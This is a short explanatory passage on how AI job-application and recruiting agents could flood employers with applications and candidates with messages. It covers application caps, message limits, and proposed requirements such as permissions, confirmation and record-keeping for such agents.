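Application limits that suit each jobseeker may not suit the market. Suppose 100 jobseekers each apply to 5 of 50 vacancies. Each employer gets 10 applications on average and, at five minutes each, can read them in 50 minutes. If AI agents let everyone apply to all 50 vacancies, each employer gets 100 applications and needs more than eight hours to read them, but there are no more jobs than before. Employers would then have more reason to let software reject people. A job site could prevent this by capping everyone's applications, whereas a jobseeker who sets a low limit alone falls behind the others.

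On the recruiter's side, an unwanted message does less harm than a wrong rejection, though the agent can't unsend the message. Zhao and Wei would require evidence that an agent stays within its permissions, asks for confirmation, doesn't repeat actions by mistake, keeps a record and can recover from errors. They also want developers to measure how many unwanted messages candidates get. At Jobindex, where human recruiters choose whom to contact, most candidates already leave messages unanswered.

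Capping messages would protect candidates from spam but make the agent's ranking more important. If a recruiter allows an agent 23 messages per vacancy and never checks whom it picks, the agent decides who hears about the job.
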